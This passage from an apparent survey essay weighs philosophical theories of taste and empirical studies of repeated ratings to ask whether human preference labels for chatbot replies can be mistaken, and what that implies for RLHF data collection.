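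If Maya and Tom are both making judgements of this kind, at least one is wrong, probably because a private liking has influenced the verdict. A majority can be wrong in the same way. The argument is weakest where it moves from shared faculties to shared pleasure, because two people can both have imagination and understanding and still find that different poems bring those faculties into harmony. A Kantian can reply that the argument only establishes a right to demand agreement, and that people often misjudge whether their own pleasure is free of private interest. This reply is consistent, but a developer cannot use it to tell whose label to trust.

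Kant's account also fits the bereavement pair poorly, because a reply to a mourner has a purpose, and Kant treated judgements that depend on an object's purpose separately from pure judgements of taste. Surveys would be needed to find out whether ordinary people demand that others agree with their judgements of taste, as Kant claimed.

### Ideal observers

In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth analysed an ethical statement as a claim about how any ideal observer would react, so its truth doesn't depend on the judge's own feeling. Such an observer knows all the non-ethical facts, can imagine every experience vividly, has no stake and no particular passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Jason Kawall notes that philosophers often give similar accounts of aesthetic properties, so the theory extends easily to the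 tone of a reply. Tom's verdict then means that any such observer would approve of the blunt reply, and every actual rater could be wrong about that.

On a view suggested by Crispin Wright, Maya and Tom may both have reasoned flawlessly from all the evidence even though one of them has a false belief. Kölbel finds it puzzling that a flawless method could lead to a false belief. Firth's theory avoids this problem because the reactions of flawless judges determine the truth, so these judges can't be wrong.

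But Firth's ideal observers are otherwise normal human beings, so they might disagree. One might have a temperament that values brevity. The definition requires every ideal observer to approve, so if they split over the blunt reply, "the blunt reply is fitting" is false. "The blunt reply is unfitting" is also false if it means that every ideal observer would disapprove. Tom would then be mistaken, and so would Maya if she held that the reply was positively unfitting. The philosopher Thomas Carson replied in 1984 that the theory can accept this result. On his view, some questions have an objectively correct answer because all ideal observers would agree on them, and others don't.

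### Ben-Moshe's modest observer

Firth admitted that any plausible description of his ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". Nir Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that human beings can't know how such a being would react and have no clear reason to care. He returns to Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who needs only the relevant facts, impartiality and sympathy. Cheng (2026), in *Nir Ben-Moshe’s new book draws on Adam Smith to explore morality*, reports his view that spectators in suitable conditions settle what merits approval, much as people with working eyes in normal daylight settle whether a thing is red.

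Ben-Moshe adds to Smith mainly by distinguishing a societal spectator from a universal one. A societal spectator knows the facts and applies the society's standards fairly. Among slaveholders, such a spectator might weigh every slaveholder's interests equally and ignore the slaves. A universal spectator takes "all concerned" to include every person an action affects, and so can condemn the society's standards. In Ben-Moshe's account, a person reaches this position gradually, by learning more about the people his society disregards and imagining himself in their situation. His conscience begins to count their interests, which makes it easier to imagine being one of them, until he sees their interests and perspectives as equal to his own.

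Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, a captain of English slave ships who became an abolitionist. In 1788 Newton wrote that he had lived among Africans and slept safely behind a door that was only a mat, to contradict people who called them savages. He also asked readers to imagine how captives who had never seen the sea would feel on board a ship. Ben-Moshe doesn't claim that Newton fully reached the universal standpoint.

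This partly provides what Smith lacked, a procedure for gaining distance from one's upbringing. It works best when the excluded people can describe their lives. It would have helped Plato less with abandoned infants, since a newborn has hardly any perspective for a critic to imagine.

The universal spectator also leaves a lot undecided. It rules out slavery and genocide but allows standards of politeness to vary between societies. Maya and Tom could both be right if they come from places with different manners. The majority could still be wrong if its members overlooked some of the people who would receive the reply. For example, a mourner whose religion requires burial within a day may find the list of tasks kinder than condolences.

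Ben-Moshe answers three objections to theories of this type. The philosopher Nick Zangwill argued that people do good because it is right, and that wanting someone's approval is a different motive. Ben-Moshe replies that people want to deserve approval. A child whose mother praises him for a drawing his brother made will eventually find the praise unsatisfying, and may later want a judge less partial than his mother.

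David Enoch asked why anyone should idealise the observer at all. Good light helps a person read a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the person sees. If reactions determine what is right, it is unclear why some conditions should be better than others. Ben-Moshe points out that people already discount verdicts from judges who are ill-informed or have a stake in the outcome. Enoch thinks this practice assumes facts independent of anyone's reaction. Ben-Moshe replies that it requires only a standard by which a whole community could be wrong, and he concedes that this doesn't refute Enoch.

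Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's work raises the question of what could justify the spectator's standard. If the spectator endorses it, the test is trivial, and if a different judge does, it isn't clear why that judge shouldn't set the standard instead. Ben-Moshe answers that actual people can endorse it by recognising the spectator as a better version of themselves. This explains why the standard could motivate them, though people can also recognise themselves in a bad ideal.

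Scholars still disagree about how to read Smith. *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator is Neither Divine nor an Ideal Observer* argues that the spectator is natural and fallible, with the limits of human imagination. Ben-Moshe's observer is also human, so the disagreement is partly about how much idealisation the term "ideal observer" implies.

### Lewis on what we would value

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, replaces the observer with ourselves and holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it in ideal conditions. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, explains that to value something is to desire to desire it. López de Sa used to smoke and loved cigarettes but wished to be rid of the craving, so he desired them without valuing them. Conditions are ideal when the person is as fully acquainted with the thing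 in imagination as they can be.

Tom may dislike condolences from a machine and wish that he could take comfort in them. An own-reaction label would then record his desire but not what he values. To find out what he values, he would have to imagine as fully as he can what it is like to receive each reply after a death. Lewis adds that a person can reach the same verdict without imagining this, and that the verdict then shows nothing about what the person values. For example, a rater may pick the gentle reply because the instructions require condolences.

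Lewis's theory handles the dispute differently depending on who "we" are. If Maya and Tom would value the same reply in ideal conditions, one of them is mistaken now, and so is the majority if it has chosen the other reply. But López de Sa takes "we" to be the people disposed to value a thing exactly as the speaker does. Nolan (2021) observes in *What Would Lewis Do?* that in the limiting case a speaker may speak only for himself. Maya and Tom would then no longer contradict each other, and Moore's objection would apply again.

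The reply, which develops a suggestion of Lewis's, is that people in conversation usually assume they are alike. While Maya and Tom assume this, their verdicts can't both be true, so they have something to argue about. If the argument shows that their dispositions differ, the dispute ends. Many arguments about taste seem to end this way. On this account, whether two raters really disagree is partly an empirical question.

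Lewis's second worry is that values might depend too much on what we happen to be like. He denies that his theory quite makes values vary with our dispositions, but admits that it comes "too close for comfort". López de Sa imagines a world where people's sense of humour has changed so much that *The Simpsons* amuses nobody. He thinks the show would not be funny there, and he takes the same view of goodness. If he is right, a lasting change in how people feel about condolences from machines could change which reply is fitting. The old labels would then be out of date, even though they were correct when raters gave them.

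### Fitting attitudes

Lewis defines value by what people would value, which leaves open whether they would be right to value it. Fitting-attitude theorists address this by defining value in terms of which responses are fitting. On their view, an admirable person is one whom it is fitting to admire, and Tom's verdict means that approval is a fitting response to the blunt reply. If Maya denies this, one of them is mistaken. A majority can also be mistaken, since a common response may not be fitting.

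The theory needs to separate reasons for thinking an attitude fitting from other reasons for having it. Suppose a demon threatens to torture everyone unless people admire him. They have an excellent reason to admire him, but the threat doesn't make him admirable. Raters can face a milder version. A bonus for agreeing with the majority gives Tom a reason to approve of the gentle reply, but no reason to think it fitting. The case is harder when a rater marks down the gentle reply because condolences from chatbots may make lonely people dependent on them. That could be a good reason not to train a model to offer condolences, even if they are just what this mourner needs.

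In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warn against inferring that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. A cruel joke can be funny even if nobody should laugh. They explain fittingness by the way an emotion presents its object. Envy presents a rival as having something desirable that one lacks, so it is unfitting if the possession is worthless, and excessive if it is only slightly desirable. Whether envy is kind or prudent does not affect whether it is fitting.

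This answer works well for fear, because people can describe danger without mentioning fear. It is less helpful for amusement or the sense that a remark is tactful, because it is hard to say what people see in the joke or remark except that it is funny or tactful. Two raters who agree on every other feature of the blunt reply may still disagree about whether it is tactful.

### Gibbard's expressivism

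In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard denies that words such as "fitting" describe a feature. On his account, a person who calls a feeling warranted expresses acceptance of norms that permit it. Tom's verdict expresses his acceptance of norms that allow approval of a blunt reply to a mourner. His dispute with Maya differs from the exchange about headaches because he isn't reporting that he accepts those norms, and she accepts norms that conflict with them.

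Maya can say that Tom is mistaken, and in doing so she expresses her own norms. Tom can likewise say that the majority is wrong, because he never used "fitting" to mean "what most people approve of". Gibbard offers no neutral way to decide between them.

Peter Geach raised the standard difficulty for theories of this kind in the 1960s. The following argument is obviously valid: "If the blunt reply is unfitting, the model should not send it. The blunt reply is unfitting. So the model should not send it." Tom can accept the first premise without expressing disapproval of the reply. If the meaning of "unfitting" consisted in expressing disapproval, the word would have different meanings in the two premises and the argument would be invalid.

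Gibbard replies by assigning each sentence a set of pairs (w, n), where w is a complete way the facts might be and n is a complete system of norms. "The blunt reply is unfitting" holds at every pair where n rules out approving of the reply given the facts in w. The first premise excludes the pairs at which the reply is unfitting but the model may send it, and the second leaves only the pairs at which the reply is unfitting. At every remaining pair, the model should not send the reply, so the conclusion follows.

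The construction reproduces the logic, but critics object that it assumes what expressivists need to explain, namely why rejecting a norm is inconsistent with accepting it in the way that disbelief is inconsistent with belief. The pairs are still useful for thinking about labels. More information could resolve a disagreement between Maya and Tom about w, such as whether the mourner has family nearby, but it won't resolve one that is only about n.

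### Relativism and faultless disagreement

Kölbel keeps the idea that verdicts are beliefs but gives up the principle that believing something untrue is always a mistake. On his view, a proposition of taste is true or false relative to a perspective, and a person is mistaken only if they believe something that isn't true in their own perspective. "The blunt reply is fitting" can be true in Tom's perspective and false in Maya's, which blocks the second and third steps of the proof.

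Some disputes about taste still involve a mistake. Kölbel's example is a man who thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. Tom would be at fault in the same way if he had skimmed the replies. Each member of a majority can be wrong by their own standards, but not merely because a minority has different tastes.

This may not preserve disagreement. Suppose "it is raining" expresses one proposition that is true at some times and false at others. Someone who believes it on Monday and someone who rejects it on Tuesday don't disagree, even though they take opposite views of the same proposition. If perspectives work as times do, Maya and Tom don't disagree either. This would be awkward for relativists. John MacFarlane explains in *Relativism and Disagreement* that their central complaint about contextualism, the family of views on which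 a verdict's content depends on the speaker, is that it can't account for disagreement.

MacFarlane answers this in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014). According to Pérez Navarro (2021), MacFarlane considers it essential to any relativism that truth depends on the context of the person assessing a claim. Maya and Tom each assess the other's verdict by their own taste and find it false. Neither can regard both verdicts as accurate, so they do disagree. This account allows only a weaker kind of faultlessness, in which each was entitled to judge as they did but neither can say that the other got it right.

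MacFarlane's view also implies that people should take back earlier evaluations when their tastes change. An adult who loved fish fingers as a child and now finds them disgusting should take back the earlier claim that fish fingers are tasty. Similarly, a rater whose taste changes between March and June should in June reject the March label, even though there was nothing wrong with giving it. For a simple subjectivist, the March label remains a true record of how the rater felt in March.

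| Account | What Tom's verdict states or expresses | Is Tom or Maya mistaken? | Can the majority be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | Tom approves of the blunt reply | No, if each knows their own feelings | Only about their own feelings |
| Kant's account of taste | Everyone ought to share Tom's response | Yes, at least one | Yes |
| Ideal observer theory | Any ideal observer would approve | Yes, and perhaps both if observers differ | Yes, even if unanimous |
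| Dispositional theory | "We" would value the reply in ideal conditions | One is, if both belong to the same "we" | Yes, if conditions are poor |
| Fitting-attitude theory | Approval is a fitting response | Yes, one | Yes |
| Expressivism | Acceptance of norms that permit approval | Each can say that the other is | Yes, by the norms of whoever is judging |
| Relativism | The reply is fitting, which is true relative to a taste | Neither need be, by their own taste | Yes, relative to a taste |

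### Proposals for AI as the impartial spectator

Some writers have suggested that a machine could play the spectator's part. In *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, Tomczak (2023) worries that the spectator depends on its society's biases. He adds that Smith doesn't clearly explain how to consult it, and that nobody can tell in advance whether its advice is justified. Tomczak thinks a model could reduce the bias if it has learned from a much wider range of people and circumstances than anyone meets in a lifetime. He intends the model as a second opinion for people who suspect they are biased, and says they should remain responsible for the decision.

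Tomczak also describes the idea's limits. A model trained on data from only one society would amplify that society's faults. Even if people could question the model and understand its answers, they might still not be able to tell whether its judgement or their own was better justified. He also thinks real sympathy requires an understanding of emotion that simple machine-learning models lack.

Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* rejects the whole project, arguing that people develop judgement through the effort of imagining how others see them, and that taking a verdict from a machine skips that effort. A parent who struggles to explain why a child can't take a friend's toy learns something they wouldn't learn from a ready-made explanation. This objection would hold even if the machine's verdicts were perfect. It is stronger against always deferring to a model than against Tomczak's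 occasional second opinion.

Il Foglio's *What if AI didn't want to destroy us* (2026) likens language models to Smith's spectator because they learn through experience and may come to imitate us. The comparison leaves out Smith's correction for ignorant or biased onlookers. A model trained on the majority vote of raters learns from onlookers' reactions, which include this correction only if the raters have already made it.

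## Experiments that repeat the same ratings

People might rate the same item differently a week later, though philosophers who ask which of two people is mistaken usually assume that neither would change their answer. Psychologists have tested whether ratings change by having people rate the same faces and paintings twice, and a few researchers have begun to do the same with chatbot replies.

### What a second rating adds

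Suppose Maya scores the gentle reply 6 out of 7 and Tom scores it 2. She may like such replies more than he does, or the difference may be temporary, because she was in a good mood or he skimmed the reply. A single score from each of them fits both explanations equally well. If they give it 6 and 2 again a week later, the difference probably reflects their tastes. If Maya now gives it 3 and Tom gives it 5, the first difference was temporary.

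Psychologists express this by splitting each score's distance from the overall average into four parts:

rating = item + rater + item-by-rater + error

A rating can be treated as the sum of four parts. The item part is how much raters in general like the reply, and its variance measures shared taste. The rater part is how generous this person is with scores. The item-by-rater part is how much more or less this person consistently likes the reply than the first two parts predict, and its variance measures private taste. Error is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. If each rater scores each item only once, the item-by-rater part and error always appear as a single sum, and no calculation can separate them. A second session makes it possible to separate them, because the item-by-rater part stays the same while the error changes.

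Call the variances of the item, item-by-rater and error parts I, P and E. Over many items, they determine two correlations:

correlation between two raters = I / (I + P + E)

correlation between one rater's two sessions = (I + P) / (I + P + E)

Generosity drops out of both, because adding a constant to someone's scores doesn't change a correlation.

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp used this reasoning to correct a common claim about beauty. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, notes that two people's ratings of the same faces typically correlate at between 0.3 and 0.5, which sounds like weak agreement. But suppose that one person's two sessions also correlated at only 0.4. Two strangers would then agree as well as a person agrees with themselves, and there would be no private taste at all. If the two sessions correlated at 0.8, half of the stable variation would be private. His beholder index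 measures that share:

beholder index = P / (P + I)

The index equals one minus the ratio of the two correlations above. It is 0 if all stable taste is shared and 1 if all of it is private. Error doesn't enter the formula, so the index doesn't measure how repeatable the ratings are.

The claim that people largely agree about faces, which Hönekopp was correcting, rested on a different statistic, Cronbach's alpha. Alpha estimates how well one panel's average scores would correlate with those of another panel of the same size, and it rises with the size of the panel. Eighty raters whose scores correlate at only 0.10 with one another would produce an alpha of 0.90. A large panel's averages can therefore be very reliable even when they poorly predict what any one member likes.

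Hönekopp also computes a second version of the index that counts differences in how generously raters score as private taste. He had some evidence for this, since raters who gave lower scores tended to look at the faces for less time. But a generous rater and a harsh one can still choose the same reply from a pair, so the first version suits preference data better.

Asking raters the same question twice is useful for choices as well as scores. A 60:40 split between the two replies to the mourner can come from raters with fixed but opposite preferences, or from raters who each pick the more popular reply 60% of the time. If they all answered twice, the raters with fixed preferences would repeat every choice, while the others would repeat 52% of theirs on average (0.6² + 0.4²).

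### Faces and abstract paintings

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied Hönekopp's method to art. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, then repeat the whole task a week later. About half rated by their own taste, while the rest had to ignore it and predict how much other people in general would like each picture. In preference-data terms, the first group gave own-reaction labels and the second gave predicted-reaction labels.

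| Estimated variance | Paintings, own taste | Paintings, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item (shared taste) | 0.460 | 0.453 | 1.179 | 1.432 |
| Item-by-rater (private taste) | 1.342 | 0.967 | 0.677 | 0.543 |
| Error | 0.653 | 0.789 | 0.480 | 0.553 |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

For women rating paintings by their own taste, the index is 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460), or 0.74. For faces it is 0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179), or 0.36. So about three quarters of the stable variation in liking for abstract paintings was private, compared with just over a third for faces. The raw correlations fit this. Two women's ratings of the paintings correlated at only about 0.2, but each woman's ratings from her two sessions correlated at 0.71 on average, so the women disagreed mainly because their tastes differed and much less because they were inconsistent.

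Asking the women to predict other people's taste lowered the index for both faces and abstract paintings, but for different reasons. With faces, shared variance rose from 1.179 to 1.432, so the women agreed more about which faces others would find attractive. With paintings, shared variance hardly changed, so the women didn't converge on a common view of what people like. The index fell only because private variance shrank, meaning their predictions were less individual. The predictions were also less repeatable, with error rising from 0.653 to 0.789.

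For each picture, Leder and colleagues compared the average rating from the women who reported their own taste with the average from those who predicted other people's. Across the 100 faces, these averages correlated at 0.98, so the two groups ranked the faces almost identically. The predictions were less accurate for the paintings, where the correlation was 0.64. Chance variation explains little of the lower correlation, because the averages for the paintings were highly reliable in both groups (Cronbach's alpha was 0.92). The predicting group seems to have shared some mistaken ideas about which paintings people like.

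They also overestimated how much people would like the paintings, by 0.7 points, and the faces, by 0.8. Leder and colleagues suggest that the women may have thought they were more critical than other people. But the women were also predicting the reactions of "others in general", a wider group than women at the University of Vienna, so some predictions that were wrong about fellow students may have been right about the public. For developers, the result suggests that predicted-reaction labels work well where people know the common standard, but that asking for them doesn't create one where none exists.

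### What the index depends on

Hönekopp's own three experiments, also with sessions a week apart, found a somewhat higher index for faces. It was 0.49 when 31 raters judged 77 white faces, and rose only to 0.56 when Asian, Black and white raters judged faces from all three groups. In the largest experiment, with 100 students, it was 0.44. He concluded that private and shared taste matter about equally for faces. Even with only 30 to 50 raters, nearly every face ranked high with someone and low with someone else.

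In 2018 Edward Vessel and colleagues published a wider comparison, *Stronger Shared Taste for Natural Aesthetic Domains than for Artifacts of Human Culture*, in which people agreed more about faces and landscapes than about artworks or the interiors and exteriors of buildings. Chatbot replies are artefacts too, but this is only weak evidence that taste in replies resembles taste in paintings, because a reply to a mourner has a practical purpose that an abstract painting lacks.

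The choice of items affects the index far more than the choice of raters does. Hönekopp recalculated the index for the faces whose average scores fell in the middle half, which were about equally attractive, and it rose to 0.84. For the most and least attractive faces together, it dropped to 0.35. Private variance was almost the same in both sets, at 0.64 and 0.68, but shared variance was 0.13 in the first and 1.26 in the second. Hume similarly wrote that people treat all tastes as equal only when the objects are nearly equal.

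How much of people's taste in chatbot replies is private therefore depends on which replies they compare. If a developer asks raters to choose between a good reply and a garbled one, nearly all the stable variation will be shared. If both replies come from the same capable model, they are likely to be close in quality, and private taste will account for much more of the stable variation. As models improve and produce fewer bad replies, raters may disagree more even though their tastes haven't changed.

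The samples also limit what Leder and colleagues' figures can show. The women were aged 19 to 33, mostly psychology students, and none was an art expert. The researchers chose pictures that varied widely in appeal, which by Hönekopp's argument lowers the index. They didn't test the differences between indices for statistical significance because they knew of no sound way to do it. The gap between paintings and faces is probably real, because it is large and the results for faces resemble Hönekopp's for women judging men, but the drop from 0.74 to 0.68 may be due to chance.

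The item-by-rater part also includes more than private taste, because anything stable that sets a rater apart adds to it. Examples are a rater who always misreads the question in the same way and one who remembers last week's scores and repeats them, though that is hard to do with 100 abstract paintings. Some raters can also share a "private" taste. Hönekopp's raters gave slightly higher scores to faces of their own race, a preference that each shared with a third of the panel.

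### Three raters and eight language models

The same arithmetic applies when researchers use a panel's ratings to measure AI systems. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models each summarised the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis. Three Bangla speakers scored all eight summaries of 290 Bangla sentences from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 judgements. In the original analysis, the researchers ranked the systems and found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs.

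That analysis tested whether the systems' averages differed by more than the leftover noise in individual scores would produce. The usual measure is an F ratio, which divides the variation between systems (here 11.85) by the variation expected from chance. Using the leftover noise of 0.64 as the measure of chance gives an F of 18.62, which would almost never arise by accident.

But leftover noise is the right comparison only if the claim is about these three people. 290 sentences each are enough to measure their own preferences among the systems very precisely. Someone choosing a model for Bangla speakers in general wants to know whether a fourth speaker would agree, and the evidence for that is how much the three differ in which systems they favour. That variation, the system-by-rater interaction, was 20.25. Dividing 11.85 by 20.25 gives an F of 0.59, well within what chance would produce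 (p = 0.76). When Sadab and Sakhawat compared the systems in pairs on this basis, none of the 28 differences was significant. Dropping one rater changed the winner in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first or last depending on who was left out.

Given this result, the panel's ratings can't be used to rank the eight systems for people outside the panel. The systems may still differ in quality, because a test with three raters can miss real differences.

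More sentences would not have helped. The uncertainty in a system's average has a part that comes from the choice of raters:

uncertainty from raters = (system-by-rater variance) / (number of raters)

Rating more sentences doesn't reduce the error that comes from raters differing in how they score particular systems. From the published figures, the system-by-rater variance is about (20.25 − 0.64) / 290, or 0.068. Dividing by three raters gives 0.023, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst systems were only 0.34 points apart. Leftover noise adds only 0.64 / (290 × 3), or 0.0007, to the variance. Ten times as many sentences would cut that to 0.00007 but leave the 0.023 unchanged.

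Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a dependable ranking would take 27 raters at the present 290 sentences, but even that may be too few. The usual estimate of the true variance between systems starts by subtracting the interaction figure from the system figure. Here that gives 11.85 − 20.25, which is negative, and statisticians treat a negative estimate as zero. The calculation behind the 27 raters requires a positive value, and it appears to treat the spread of the eight observed averages as the true spread. If the systems don't really differ in how much Bangla speakers like them, adding raters won't produce a dependable ranking.

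Part of the raters' disagreement came from how much they rewarded length. One added about a third of a point for each extra emoji, another added less than a tenth of a point, and the third showed no clear effect. Systems that produced more emojis therefore scored higher on average. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only summaries of equal length, the ranking changed almost completely, and Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first. This model counts a stable liking for long answers as private taste, though a developer may not want to train on it.

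All three raters were university-educated and of similar age, and three people are too few to give a good estimate of how much people vary. Larger datasets support the general point, with a qualification. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings to simulate two models, randomly altered 30% of one model's answers, and counted how many labels it took to detect that this model was worse. One dataset consisted of social media comments that raters had judged in batches of 20. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 labels if the simulation picked new raters for every comment, but 2,500 if it kept the same raters throughout a batch, as had happened in reality.

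For some measures, including accuracy on those comments, collecting one label per comment was most efficient. This is compatible with the emoji result, because many batches with one rater each still bring in many raters. A developer can add raters by having more people judge each item or by giving different items to different people, but not by collecting more labels from the same three people.

### Answers without opinions

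In the studies of faces and paintings, raters mostly agreed with themselves, but on other questions people often don't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides, and answers four years apart correlated about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer interval should have produced more change. Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions on an issue and others were answering essentially at random. He called the second group's answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could make people with real opinions look just as unstable.

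Research on decision-making suggested a less drastic explanation. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no existing preference to report, so they construct one when asked. The political scientist John Zaller held that people have several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. A rater who thinks that mourners need both comfort and practical help might choose the gentle reply three times in four. As Ghafouri and colleagues accept, that is a weak preference, and a developer can reasonably train on it, whereas a non-attitude contains nothing to train on. Weak preferences and non-attitudes both raise the error variance, so a second session can show that a rater's answers are unstable but not why.

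Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in two existing datasets that use scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies in their own conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The researchers used software to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

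They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to come from a much larger pool of pairs with similar prompts, and PRISM participants often scored several models' replies to one prompt. A rater who gives a good reply 80 and a bad reply 40 isn't being inconsistent. The smaller set has the same problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies.

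When the model also had to be the same, 44 exact repeats remained, with scores 35 points apart on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classed these mostly as non-attitudes or constructed preferences. The repeats arose by chance, when someone typed the same thing twice and got the same answer word for word, which is most likely with short, formulaic exchanges. Greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries made up 18 of the 44. Some cases also overlap, since the rater who gave the reply to "Hello" three different scores could supply three pairs.

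The paper doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves. They also can't show how common non-attitudes are in preference data, since developers seldom ask raters to compare greetings.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 pleasantries and seven of the eight factual questions as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 other cases. This pattern was close to inevitable because they had assigned causes largely by content, though they present it as evidence that their categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that nobody can observe what a rater was thinking.

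A simpler explanation is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. Neither point rules out lapses, because a rater can pass a check and then skim a greeting, and raters may pay less attention to dull content. Their categories also make carelessness hard to detect. They counted a case as a measurement failure only when the chatbot had plainly failed, for example by repeating the user's message, and the rater still gave a fairly high score. A careless score for a good reply such as "Hi there!" would have counted as a non-attitude. The distinction matters little to a developer who only wants to remove bad labels, but more to one choosing between hiring more careful raters and asking better questions.

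### Harm ratings and flipped verdicts

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar requests. They judged three pairs equivalent. On those, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

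Whether two versions of a request are equivalent is partly a matter of opinion, though. The first version of the reactor request averaged 80 and the second averaged 65. A gap that large means many raters scored the first version higher, perhaps because one version was about ignoring alarms and the other about suppressing automatic shutdown. If so, part of the difference comes from the items, in the terms of the four-part model, rather than from error. The other two pairs showed almost no difference on average, but for one of them, about how to look for weaknesses in software, 22% of raters still gave scores more than 30 points apart. This is better evidence that individual raters are inconsistent or respond to wording in their own ways.

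Ghafouri and colleagues divided the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They report that the more consistent half rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average, and that leaving out the inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. If inconsistent raters are also more lenient, training a model on everyone's averaged labels would make it too permissive.

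However, the researchers measured inconsistency across different requests on the same theme, such as child safety or privacy, not across repeated ratings of the same request. They divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation expected among the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. Suppose one rater gives every request about self-harm a score near 100, while another gives 90 to a request for methods and 30 to a question about warning signs. The second would tend to look less consistent because they distinguish between requests, even if both raters would repeat every score exactly a month later. Strict raters also have less room to vary, since many of their scores are near the top of the scale. These effects could account for the entire 13-point gap.

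To obtain the flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 requests, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 is only 11%, and the two counts must be added to get close to 18.6%. The makers of the dataset also chose requests on which people disagree, so many majorities were already thin. A useful control would have been to leave out half of the raters at random and count the flips, but the paper doesn't report one. Like the emoji rankings, the result shows that verdicts on disputed requests depend on who sits on a small panel, but not that removing inconsistent raters makes the labels more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether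 removing them improves a reward model.

Their practical proposal is sounder than these estimates. They suggest showing each rater 5–8% of items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. For a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would cost $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, which is enough to catch someone answering at random but not to compare ordinary raters. With 20 repeated items, a rater who makes the same choice 70% of the time on average could easily score between 50% and 90%.

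### Choosing between chatbot replies again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small planned repeat. Participants compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which used personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs in total again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases (68%). The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

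These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they had more reason to care than most paid raters do, and greetings can't explain the result. Still, about a third of their choices didn't hold for three days, though some of those may have moved to "about the same" rather than reversed. With only 75 judgements, the true share that held could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, even if the judgements were independent, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers still relied on that difference when they decided to test their reward model only on strong preferences.

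Repeat agreement also limits how well any reward model can predict a rater's choices. Leaving ties aside, suppose every participant has a favourite in each pair and picks it 80% of the time. They would repeat 68% of their choices (0.8² + 0.2²), and a model that always predicted the favourite would be right 80% of the time. But the same 68% would result if people had fixed preferences on 36% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, as Converse believed many survey respondents did. The best possible model would then be right only 68% of the time. Distinguishing these cases would take at least four answers from each person to the same question.

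### Whether raters' working conditions shift their labels

Averaging removes error only if different raters' errors are unrelated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work under the same strain may make related errors. People who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide might come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If many of them changed in the same way, a gentle reply to a mourner would gain votes that the same people wouldn't have given it when rested.

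If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing the gentle reply by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53:47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift. A reward model that fits the 53:47 split exactly gives the gentle reply an advantage of ln(0.53 / 0.47), or 0.12.

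Training can then enlarge the effect. In theory, the odds that the language model produces the gentle reply are multiplied by exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

These numbers are all illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts, and they acknowledge that little is known about people who compare replies. Four of their five predictions concern how finished models behave, for example that excessive comforting should appear mostly in conversations about distress. A developer could produce the same pattern on purpose, as they recognise, so finding it would be weak evidence about raters. The fifth prediction is that raters' preference for comforting replies grows with the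 amount of distressing material they have read. Testing it requires records that only developers and their vendors hold.

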